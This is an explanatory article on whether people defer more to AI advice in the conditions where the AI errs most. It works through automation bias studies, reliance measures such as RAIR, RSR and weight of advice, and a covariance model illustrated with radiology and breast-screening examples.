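# Does human deference to AI rise in the same conditions where AI accuracy falls?

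## What does it mean for deference and AI error to rise together?

When an AI system advises on a decision, a person usually has the final say, and the main protection against the system's mistakes is that this person will notice them. For example, a radiologist might read scans with an AI's suggested reading beside each one. Most scans are ordinary, and on those she compares the AI's reading with her own and overrules it the few times it is wrong. When a scan is ambiguous, with a faint shadow that could be a tumour or an old scar, she doubts her own judgment and tends to accept the AI's reading. But the AI also errs far more often on ambiguous scans, so she is least likely to catch its mistakes where they are most common.

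Real clinicians may not behave this way. A radiologist could just as easily approve the fortieth normal scan of the morning with little scrutiny and become suspicious when something looks odd. Her lapses would then fall where the AI seldom errs, so they would do less harm. The same question arises for pilots, forecasters and people asking a chatbot about a rash. It also matters for regulation, because human oversight is useful only to the extent that it catches errors, and the European Union's AI Act requires ongoing human oversight of diagnostic AI, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026).

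### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Reliance, or deference, means letting an AI's output settle a decision. It is a behavior, and it may not match what people say they feel. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust because the wish to save time or effort also affects whether people rely on a tool.

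Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the same definitions, and its scheme for classifying outcomes shows a problem with how overreliance is traditionally scored. A person may reach a wrong answer alone, see the AI give the same wrong answer, and keep it. The traditional scoring counts this as overreliance, although the AI may not have influenced the answer. To identify such cases, researchers need a pre-advice answer, which the person records before seeing the AI's output. The problem is probably more common with ambiguous scans, where the same shadow can mislead both the radiologist and the software.

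Automation bias is a habit that produces overreliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues: people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They rely on the system instead of checking the evidence, so they miss problems it failed to flag (omission errors) or follow its wrong instructions (commission errors).

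In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow the aid when it is wrong. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated flight task, some of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. When the aid was silent, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, while students working without it missed 0.18. When the aid contradicted the gauges, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. Yet they guessed that its instructions were about 82% reliable, below the true figure of 94%, so they would have appeared too sceptical, if anything, on a trust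 questionnaire. Students with the aid also scored better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, even though they did far worse on the events it missed. The participants were undergraduates doing a laboratory task, so the exact rates may not apply to pilots.

To tell whether deference rises with error, we need two numbers for each condition (a class of situations, such as routine or unfamiliar cases). The error rate is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, including silence when the AI should have raised an alarm. The acceptance rate is the share of those wrong outputs that people accept.

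*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports both AI error and human deference for a single condition. On 122 low-confidence questions, the kind for which its pipeline depends on human input, the AI was wrong on 76 (62%). Participants who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time. These figures do not show that people deferred more on these questions than on others, because that comparison also requires the acceptance rate on high-confidence questions.

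### Stress, novelty and uncertainty

Descriptions of automation bias often combine several dangers. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* places the greatest risk where the operator is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a scenario in which a usually reliable system confidently reports a low risk of malignancy for a patient unlike those in its training data, and a busy clinician does not question it. The scenario is believable, but it combines a shortage of time, which affects the clinician, with an unfamiliar patient, who affects the software, at least at first.

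Stress here means that a person is short of time or attention. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people whose mental capacity is overstretched may default to a model's output without checking it. Challen and colleagues report that users are least likely to catch errors when they are juggling several tasks at the end of a shift with a system that has generally been reliable. Even a little extra work seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took additional effort. These findings concern how readily people accept AI errors, not how often the AI makes them. If the AI errs just as often when its users are stressed as when they are not, stress lets more errors through, but deference and error do not rise together. They would rise together if the rush also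 degraded the AI's inputs, for instance through blurred images or half-completed records.

A case is novel when it is unlike past cases. For an AI, the past cases are its training data, and researchers call a difference between those data and the cases it meets in use a distribution shift. Challen and colleagues discuss a system that read eye scans well from one model of scanner but poorly from another, until its developers added a step to normalise the images. They also discuss a system that predicted acute kidney injury and raised more false alarms over the years as the condition became less common. Neither change would necessarily look strange to a doctor. An ophthalmologist who opens a scan from the other scanner still sees a retina, and may accept the AI's reading about as readily as before even though the AI is now wrong more often. A case can also be new to the doctor but familiar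 to the AI, and then the doctor's deference may change while the AI's error rate does not.

Under uncertainty, when the evidence does not settle the answer, AI error and human acceptance have an obvious reason to rise together, because the person and the AI lack the same information. Challen and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts a low risk of disease when some of the relevant data are absent. If the system does not signal low confidence, the clinician may not realise how unreliable the prediction is, and has less evidence to contradict it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a similar idea, and finds that overreliance rises from about 0.02 on easy tasks to 0.38 on hard ones. Those numbers come from software agents rather than people, so they are closer to a hypothesis than to evidence. Accepting an AI's errors is also not always foolish,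 since a person who would do even worse alone may have good reason to follow a weak AI.

AI systems tend to fail at things people find simple and succeed at things people find difficult, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". To study how this pattern affects reliance, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool at drawing diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams. More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid did not differ significantly between people who saw failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw failures on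 hard ones (25 cents). These averages don't show whether people bid less for the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong, and the experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not acceptance of a wrong result. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that AI makes more errors on the cases people find harder.

### What the averages leave out

Suppose a hospital knows how often its AI errs and how often, on average, its staff accept an error. Multiplying the two looks like a reasonable estimate of how many decisions end with someone accepting a wrong output. The estimate needs one correction:

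*share of decisions with an accepted AI error = average error rate × average acceptance rate + covariance across conditions*

Let condition $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of all cases, with error rate $e_i$ and acceptance rate $a_i$. Bars mark averages that weight each condition by its share of cases. Then

$$\sum_i w_i e_i a_i = \bar{e}\,\bar{a} + \sum_i w_i (e_i - \bar{e})(a_i - \bar{a})$$

The left side is the true figure. The last sum is the reliance-error covariance. Each condition's term in that sum is the difference between its error rate and the average error rate, multiplied by the difference between its acceptance rate and the average acceptance rate, and weighted by its share of cases. The covariance is positive when people accept wrong output more often in conditions where the AI errs more, and negative when they accept it less often there. The equation is plain algebra, so it holds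 however people behave. It comes from engineers' models of redundant components, which *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applied to breast screening.

Take two hospitals with the same AI and the same mix of patients. Routine scans are 80% of the total, and the AI errs on 5% of them. Hard scans are the other 20%, and it errs on 30%. At Hospital A the staff accept 40% of the wrong readings on routine scans and 80% on hard ones. At Hospital B they accept 50% on routine scans and 40% on hard ones. For every 1,000 scans this gives:

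| | Routine scans (800) | Hard scans (200) | All scans (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI readings | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Accepted at Hospital A | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| Accepted at Hospital B | 20 | 24 | 44 |

Both hospitals have an average error rate of 10% and an average acceptance rate of 48% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% at Hospital A, and 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% at Hospital B). Multiplying these averages would put accepted errors at 4.8% of decisions. The true figure at Hospital A is 6.4%, so the covariance adds 1.6 percentage points, and a fifth of its scans produce three quarters of its accepted errors. The true figure at Hospital B is 4.4%, so the covariance subtracts 0.4 points. Hospital A accepts 45% more errors than Hospital B, even though their average error and acceptance rates are the same.

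With only two conditions, the covariance is the product of the two shares of cases, the gap in error rates and the gap in acceptance rates. For Hospital A that is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.016. If either gap is zero, the covariance is zero, so a rushed shift that doesn't change the AI's error rate adds nothing to it. The covariance also depends on the mix of patients. If hard scans went from 20% to 40% of Hospital A's work and nobody changed their habits, accepted errors would rise from 6.4% to 10.8% of decisions.

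The 48% is an average over kinds of scan, which a supervisor could estimate by planting wrong readings among routine and hard scans in their usual proportions. The share of the AI's own errors that get through is a different figure, 64% at Hospital A and 44% at Hospital B. Multiplying that share by the 10% error rate gives the right total with no correction. But a hospital can calculate it only if someone finds out afterwards which readings were wrong, and even then a single figure would not show that Hospital A's staff catch 60% of the errors on routine scans and 20% on hard ones.

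People do multiply average error rates in practice. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI can still make laboratories safer, and calculates that a researcher who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 30% will together miss 6%. That holds only if the two sets of misses are unrelated. Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is when errors become correlated, as when people defer uncritically to wrong output. The 20% also describes a researcher working without the AI, and a person's record alone can be a very bad guide to how that person will check a machine. In Skitka's experiment, students without an aid missed about 3% of the six critical events, while students whose aid gave no alert missed about 41%.

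The plain agreement rate, the share of all outputs that people accept, is the easiest statistic to collect, but it is even worse. If staff at both hospitals accept every correct reading, agreement is 96.4% at Hospital A and 94.4% at Hospital B. A manager could easily dismiss that difference as noise or even count it in Hospital A's favour. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported agreement with the AI. Raees and Papangelis note that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, and they found that researchers often leave task difficulty out of the measurement. Average accuracy and average reliance cannot show how well human review works. For that, a hospital has to know how often the AI is wrong in each kind of case and how often staff accept those errors.

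## Why would people lean on AI more when it is weaker, and when is that reasonable?

The radiologist who defers on ambiguous scans may simply believe that she reads them badly, whether or not she thinks the AI reads them well. John Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray developed this idea in the early 1990s with a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose controls people could work by hand or leave to automatic controllers. They argued that people hand over control when their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in their own skill. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) combined ratings of trust and self-confidence with each operator's individual bias in a statistical model, which accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the three controllers.

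If this account is right, reliance can rise in hard cases without any rise in trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI but not how much they trusted it. In a small study by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people kept closer to an AI's text when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the system. It contrasts this with an earlier study of chess players, in which self-confidence was the main factor. These effects would make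 deference rise with AI error only if the AI also does worse where people feel unsure.

### The cost of checking

Someone who could find an AI's mistake may still decide that looking for it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of doing or checking a task against the value of getting it right. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, in which a simulated AI picked one of four exits from a maze and was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard).

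In the first study, with 340 people, participants who saw only the AI's answer accepted wrong answers more often on medium mazes than on easy ones. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this route ran through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighting to help on medium mazes, but it made no clear difference on easy or medium ones. It reduced overreliance on hard mazes, presumably because spotting a line that crosses a wall takes far less work than solving a huge maze.

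The other studies changed the effort and the reward more directly:

- In the second, 170 new participants read the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it highlighted, and about as many as people who got no explanation.
- The third was exploratory and added 31 people on hard mazes. For 15 of them the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and they accepted none of the wrong answers.
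- In the fourth, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either $0.01 or $0.50 per correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger.
- In the fifth, 76 people chose between more pay and more help. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

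So a harder task doesn't necessarily increase overreliance, as long as checking the AI's answer stays easy. But the AI was equally accurate on mazes of every size, so the studies didn't test how people respond when a harder task also makes the AI less accurate. Mazes also have a definite solution that anyone can find with enough patience, which may not be true of a faint shadow on a scan.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied cases that are hard because several answers look plausible. They asked 200 people to guess professions from short biographies, and scored a biography as harder if people working without AI disagreed more about it. Acceptance of wrong AI answers rose steeply with difficulty. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer reduced acceptance on easy biographies but not on hard ones, where readers had no firm view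 of their own to check the answer against. Part of the rise may have little to do with the AI, because some people would have picked the same wrong profession unaided. The AI increased agreement with the wrong answer at every level of difficulty, but the raw acceptance rates don't show whether its influence grew with difficulty.

### Judging an AI by whether it agrees

People could correct for these tendencies if they knew how often the AI was right in hard cases. But they often don't know, because the outcome of a diagnosis or an investment becomes clear late or never. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested how people judge a model without such feedback. They asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their date again, with help from one of three models. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to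 feel confident about. Each model was right on 70% of these cases, but one matched the majority's opinion on 40% of them, another on 70% and the third on 100%.

The participants then saw ten cases that people tend to feel unsure about, on which the three models gave identical predictions. People whose model had always matched the majority switched to its answers more often than people whose model had matched it least. They also agreed with it more when it was wrong. The models had been equally accurate, so accuracy did not justify the extra reliance. People can thus come to trust an AI on cases they feel sure about and carry that trust over to cases they don't. This is especially likely for people who share a bias with the AI, since they will take its agreement as a sign of quality. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to a related finding, that people examine an AI's reasoning less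 closely when they agree with its conclusion.

Lu and Yin then ran the experiment with 466 new people and told them, before the unsure cases, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of the earlier ones. Reliance now followed the stated accuracy, and past agreement no longer had a clear effect. But an overall accuracy figure can also mislead. For example, the AI in the two hospitals described earlier is right on 90% of all scans but only 70% of the hard ones.

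### Evidence that people can hold back

Some people who feel unsure do not simply defer to AI. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people identified objects in images that the researchers had distorted to varying degrees. They had help from an AI on 192 of the 256 images. The AI was worse than people in one group, about as good in another, and better in the third. All three groups did better with the AI than without it.

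When participants had low confidence, the AI was weaker too, and often wrong. Yet their answers were far more accurate than if they had always copied it. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people know how good they are at recognising everyday objects, that rating their confidence made them think more carefully, and that they learned patterns in the AI's answers from feedback after every image. The display also showed the AI's confidence in shades of green. A radiologist may lack all of these advantages, except perhaps knowledge of her own skill.

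Beating a policy of always copying the AI is a weak test, because people could pass it while still accepting many wrong answers. Participants also gave their confidence ratings with the AI's prediction already on the screen, so some low ratings may have been a response to the AI's visible uncertainty.

*Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the opposite result with the same kind of images. Its 34 participants had six seconds to give their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. An electrode cap measured their mental workload. On high-workload images, people were much worse at resisting wrong AI answers but no better at adopting right ones, so they had become worse at telling when to switch rather than simply more trusting.

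The measure probably exaggerates the change, though. It counted switching from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer as overreliance, but excluded cases where people kept their own wrong answer. People start with more wrong answers on hard images, so the score would look worse there even if they were no more willing to switch.

The AI's accuracy is a bigger problem for reading this result as misplaced trust. The AI was right on about 80% of images at both levels of workload, while people working alone fell well below that on the high-workload ones. Even with the AI's help they did worse than the AI alone, so they would have scored higher by following it every time on the images where they supposedly relied on it too much.

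### When following a weaker AI makes sense

Whether someone should follow an AI depends on how well that person would do alone on the same cases. How well the AI does on other cases doesn't matter. Suppose that a radiologist reads 90% of routine scans correctly, and that the AI reads 95% of routine scans and 70% of hard ones correctly. Its error rate on hard scans is six times as high. What she should do about that depends on how far her own accuracy falls:

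| | Radiologist alone | AI | Effect of following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scans | 90% | 95% | gains 5 points |
| Hard scans, if she falls to 50% | 50% | 70% | gains 20 points |
| Hard scans, if she falls to 80% | 80% | 70% | loses 10 points |

In the second row, she has more reason to follow the AI on hard scans than on routine ones, even though it is much less accurate on the hard ones. In the third row, the same AI with the same error rate makes her less accurate.

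The table assumes that she either always follows the AI or never does. If she can tell which of its readings are wrong, she can do better than either policy. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, at least one of them would be right on 85% of hard scans in the second row (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) and on 94% in the third (1 − 0.2 × 0.3). She could reach those figures only by always picking the better answer, and they would be lower if the same shadows misled both her and the AI.

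If she reads 200 hard scans alone and gets only half right, she misreads 100 of them. If she copies the AI every time, she passes on its 60 errors, so her patients are better off. But she catches none of those errors, and a regulator who relies on her to catch them is mistaken. A positive covariance between reliance and AI error is therefore a hazard for oversight, but it does not prove that anyone trusts the AI irrationally.

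Some common tests of overreliance miss this. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several, including one that checks whether people accept an AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right. The radiologist in the second row would fail that test if she accepted every hard reading from an AI that is right 70% of the time. Yet if she cannot tell good readings from bad ones, accepting a random 70% and using her own judgment for the rest would lower her accuracy from 70% to 64%. A better test on the same list compares how often people accept wrong suggestions on cases they would have got right alone with how often they accept right suggestions on cases they would have got wrong.

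Relying on an AI can be reasonable even for people who are poor at catching its errors, as a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows. They gave 100 people ten difficult puzzles, with an AI that was right on six. People solved 24.6% of the puzzles without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, depending on what else they saw beside its answer. But when the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 16.2% to 37.5% of the time.

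People can also defer too little in hard cases, because they don't realise how badly they are doing. In the 27-person study, participants got 37.0% of the puzzles right before seeing the AI's answers, with an average confidence of 3.66 out of 5. Seeing the answers raised their accuracy to only 49.8%, although the researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* simulates agents that can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. It scores their regret, the value they lose by not taking the best option. On hard tasks, a weak AI produced more overreliance than a strong one (0.280 against 0.119) but less regret (0.167 against 0.441). With the weak AI, solving the task alone would have gone badly too, which suggests that accepted errors may do less damage when the alternatives are also poor. The overreliance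 score counts accepted errors across all decisions, so it rises with the AI's error rate even if agents accept its answers no more readily. A study of real people would have to measure that readiness separately from the error rate. In another run, agents could see their peers using the AI without checking, and as that influence grew, the share of choices that involved checking fell from 29% to 0.2%. The modeller built peer influence into the agents' choices, so the effect still has to be tested in real workplaces.

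### What should change under stress, novelty and uncertainty

Stress should mostly impair the person, so relying more on the AI under stress is reasonable unless the AI's inputs have also gotten worse. Experiments on time pressure can show whether people do rely on it more.

A case can be new to the AI, to the person, or to both. Suppose that scans from an unfamiliar machine cut the AI's accuracy from 95% to 70% but leave the radiologist's at 90%. Following the AI used to raise her accuracy by 5 points and now lowers it by 20, so she should rely on it much less. But her confidence and the effort of checking the AI haven't changed, so neither prompts her to do so. If the case is new only to her, she should rely on the AI more. If it is new to both, how her reliance should change depends on whose accuracy falls further.

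Uncertainty should usually make both the person and the AI less accurate, but the person's accuracy may fall less, for instance if she can examine the patient or order another scan. Deferring to the AI then gives up that advantage. She may also not defer, since people sometimes reject algorithms in uncertain domains. Experiments that make the task harder for people but hold the AI's accuracy fixed cannot settle whether deferring is wise when the AI gets worse on the same cases. They make deferring look wiser than it would be with such an AI.

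## How can the link between deference and error be measured?

When a radiologist and her software both miss a tumour, the software may have misled her, or she might have missed it without the software. A hospital's records look the same in either case. To measure the link between deference and error, researchers have to tell these cases apart and also find out how often the AI is wrong in each condition.

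### A model from breast screening

Strigini and colleagues built their model around software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They considered only patients with cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer. The machine fails when it doesn't mark the relevant features, and the human reader fails when she doesn't recall the patient for more tests.

They began with a simpler model, in which the reader searches the film herself and then checks the machine's marks, so that a feature escapes only if both miss it. They gave this up because nobody could be sure that readers really worked that way, or that the marks left the rest of their reading unchanged. The model they preferred allows the machine to affect the reader in any way at all. For each class of cases $x$ it uses three quantities:

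- $m(x)$ is the machine's failure rate.
- $h(x)$ is the reader's failure rate when the machine succeeds.
- $t(x)$ is the reader's failure rate when the machine fails, minus $h(x)$.

$t$ is 0 if the reader is right equally often whether the machine is right or wrong, and 1 if she is right exactly when the machine is right.

Within a class, the machine succeeds in a share $1-m$ of cases, and there the reader fails at rate $h$. In the other cases she fails at rate $h+t$. Her overall failure rate is therefore

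$$(1-m)h + m(h+t) = h + mt$$

The average over all classes, weighted by their shares of cases, includes a covariance term, as in the example of the two hospitals:

$$\text{share of cancers missed} = \bar{h} + \bar{m}\,\bar{t} + \mathrm{cov}(m,t)$$

Here $t$ replaces the acceptance rate. Unlike that rate, it leaves out failures that would be expected even if the machine had got the case right.

Strigini and colleagues illustrated the model with invented but realistic numbers for a trial:

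| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 80% | 20% |
| Machine failure rate, $m$ | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader failure rate when the machine succeeds, $h$ | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Reader failure rate when the machine fails | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Difference, $t$ | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Share of cancers missed, $h + mt$ | 0.143 | 0.605 |

Overall, the reader misses 0.235 of the cancers. She would miss 0.192 even if the machine never failed, provided she responded to its successes as she does now. The machine's failures add the other 0.043. Of that, 0.018 is the product of the average machine failure rate (0.138) and the average $t$ (0.132), and the remaining 0.025 is covariance. So more than half of the added misses arise because the machine fails most often in the class where the reader's result depends on it most.

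This affects which errors are worth fixing. Strigini and colleagues assumed that 90% of cases in ordinary use would be easy. Improving the machine on difficult cases would then prevent more missed cancers, even though easy cases would produce about 60% of the machine's failures. Cutting its failure rate on difficult cases to a tenth of its original value would lower the share of cancers missed from 0.189 to 0.171. The same improvement on easy cases would lower it only to 0.187.

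If the rates within each class stay the same, simple arithmetic can adjust a trial's results to the mix of cases in ordinary use. But those rates may change. Fewer than 1% of screened patients have cancer, and trials include a much higher share so that they can finish in a reasonable time. Readers who see cancer more often may search differently. Readers may also grow complacent as they get used to the machine, or learn to spot its failures.

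### Shared difficulty can look like influence

Strigini and colleagues warn that a high $t$ doesn't prove that the machine influences anyone. A class may contain easier cases on which both the reader and the machine tend to succeed, and harder ones on which both tend to fail. Here is an invented example in which the reader ignores the machine completely:

| | Moderately hard (100 cases) | Very hard (100 cases) | Combined (200 cases) |
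|---|---|---|---|
| Machine fails | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Reader's failure rate, whatever the machine does | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Reader fails when the machine fails | 2 of 10 | 63 of 70 | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Reader fails when the machine succeeds | 18 of 90 | 27 of 30 | 45 of 120 (38%) |

Within each column of 100 cases, $t$ is zero, but for the combined class it is 0.44, close to the 0.50 for difficult cases in the trial table. Training the reader to distrust the machine would achieve nothing, but an analyst with only the combined figures might conclude that the machine was misleading the reader and recommend such training.

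Finer classes help, but some differences in difficulty will always remain. Researchers can do better by recording what the reader thought before she saw the machine's output, or by showing readers the same case with correct or wrong advice assigned at random. Both groups then face equally hard cases, so any difference in their answers comes from the advice.

### Why agreement is not reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures based on the answer a person gives before seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people keep their answer when it was right and the AI is wrong. Neither measure uses cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those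 cases can't show whether the advice made any difference.

To see why this matters, imagine 100 wrong AI readings of routine scans and 100 of hard ones, where each scan is either normal or abnormal:

| | Routine scans | Hard scans |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist was already wrong and stays wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Radiologist was right and switches to the AI's reading | 18 of 90 | 10 of 50 |
| Wrong readings accepted | 28 | 60 |
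| Correct resistance (RSR) | 80% | 80% |

The acceptance rate more than doubles on hard scans, although the radiologist is no more willing to give up a right answer on them. The hospital still has a problem if the AI also errs more on hard scans, but making her warier of the AI would not help with the 50 hard scans she misread on her own. For those, she would need another source of information, such as a further test.

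Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake before and after seeing an AI's verdict. People who saw only the verdict mostly kept their own answers. They gave up a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time (the RAIR) and a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%). Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people rejected right advice almost as often. Other participants also saw which words had influenced the AI, and they switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6%. That looks more like an ability to tell good advice from bad, though the difference in RAIR between the groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

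The accuracy of final decisions cannot replace these measures. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that accuracy can improve simply because people follow the AI more. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. People who follow it at random half the time get 50% right. If they follow it at random 90% of the time, they get 66% right, but the share of all decisions in which they accept an AI error rises from 15% to 27%.

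*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) directly checks for this problem. Explanations raised its overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The higher score therefore doesn't show that people got better at spotting errors.

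People can also follow an AI as often as they should but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. They then divide lost performance into the loss from following the AI too much or too little and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 scans. The AI is right on 90% of one half and 30% of the other, and she can tell the halves apart. She would get 80 scans right by following the AI on the first half and trusting herself on the second. If she instead follows it on 50 scans picked at random, she gets only 50 right. She still follows the AI at the ideal rate, so all 30 extra errors come from following it in the wrong cases.

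### Weight of advice

Many forecasts and estimates are numbers, and people can move part of the way towards the AI's answer. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{pre-advice answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{pre-advice answer}}$$

If a planner expects 40 hospital admissions, the AI predicts 60, and she settles on 55, her weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. Rearranging the formula shows how much of the AI's error she takes on:

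$$\text{final error} = (1-w)\times\text{own error} + w\times\text{AI's error}$$

If 45 patients turn up, her first estimate was 5 too low and the AI's was 15 too high. Her final error is 0.25 × (−5) + 0.75 × 15, which is 10 too high. The AI's contribution is its weight multiplied by its error, so averaging the two separately can mislead, just as average acceptance and error rates can. The harm is greatest when people give the AI a high weight in the cases where its error is largest.

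The weight doesn't show whether moving towards the AI was wise. It is also undefined when the person and the AI give the same number, and unstable when their numbers are close. A study of whether reliance rises with AI error should therefore report the weight separately for each condition, together with the typical error of the AI and that of the person.

### Stress tests

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposed a set of measures for what happens to people's performance when an AI becomes unreliable, and applied them to data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. For individual decisions, Liu looks only at cases where the AI is wrong and compares the share that people get right before and after seeing its advice. Three of the studies gave these results:

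| | Art (244 people) | Dermatology (223 people) | Trip planning (258 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% | 47.3% |
| Right after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% | 45.7% |
| Change in percentage points | −17.2 | −7.1 | −1.6 |

In the dermatology study, final answers alone would greatly overstate the harm done by wrong advice. People ended up wrong on 56% of the cases with wrong advice, but they had been wrong on 49% before they saw it. Their rate of correct resistance was high (85.1%, compared with 66.6% in the art study), but they also made little use of good advice. Their rate of correct switching was 10.0%, compared with 30.6% in the art study. In the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation of −0.42), so some of their apparent resilience was probably a general reluctance to follow the AI.

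The trip-planning study varied how complex the problems were. Across its six combinations of complexity and uncertainty, the share of right answers after wrong advice ranged from 20.9% to 72.1%, and it differed strongly with complexity. Much of that difference was there before anyone saw the AI's advice. Once Liu adjusted for the answers people gave before the advice, the effect of complexity was much weaker and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.119). The unadjusted shares are therefore not enough to conclude that harder problems make people defer more to a wrong AI, although complexity may still affect deference.

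Liu also tracks performance over time in a chess study with 100 participants. One group's AI was right 80% of the time for the first 20 decisions and 20% for the last ten. The group's final answers were right 69.6% of the time in the ten decisions before the change, 20.8% in the first five after it, and 32.8% in the last five. Liu divides each of the two later figures by the first and averages the two ratios to get a score of 0.385, where 1 would mean no loss. The answers people gave before seeing the advice did not show a similar drop.

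But scores can fall when the AI gets worse even if deference doesn't rise. If people accept wrong moves as readily after the change as before it, the gap in acceptance rates and the covariance are both zero, even though their scores drop sharply. The 20.8% score is about what they would have got by copying the AI every time. The later recovery suggests that they had begun to accept fewer wrong moves, which would make the covariance negative over a longer period.

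### What planted errors can and cannot measure

In the chess study, as in many other experiments, the experimenters decided how often the AI would be wrong. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on whether reliance and error rise together. If experimenters plant errors in 20% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, the covariance between reliance and the error rate across the two groups is zero whatever the participants do.

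For example, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, inserted plausible misinformation into the answers of a chatbot built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They checked how much of it reached the finished work of 77 people who were solving a quiz, summarising an article or planning a trip. This measures how people respond to false statements, but because the researchers inserted the misinformation, it cannot show whether the chatbot makes more false statements of its own when people are most inclined to believe them.

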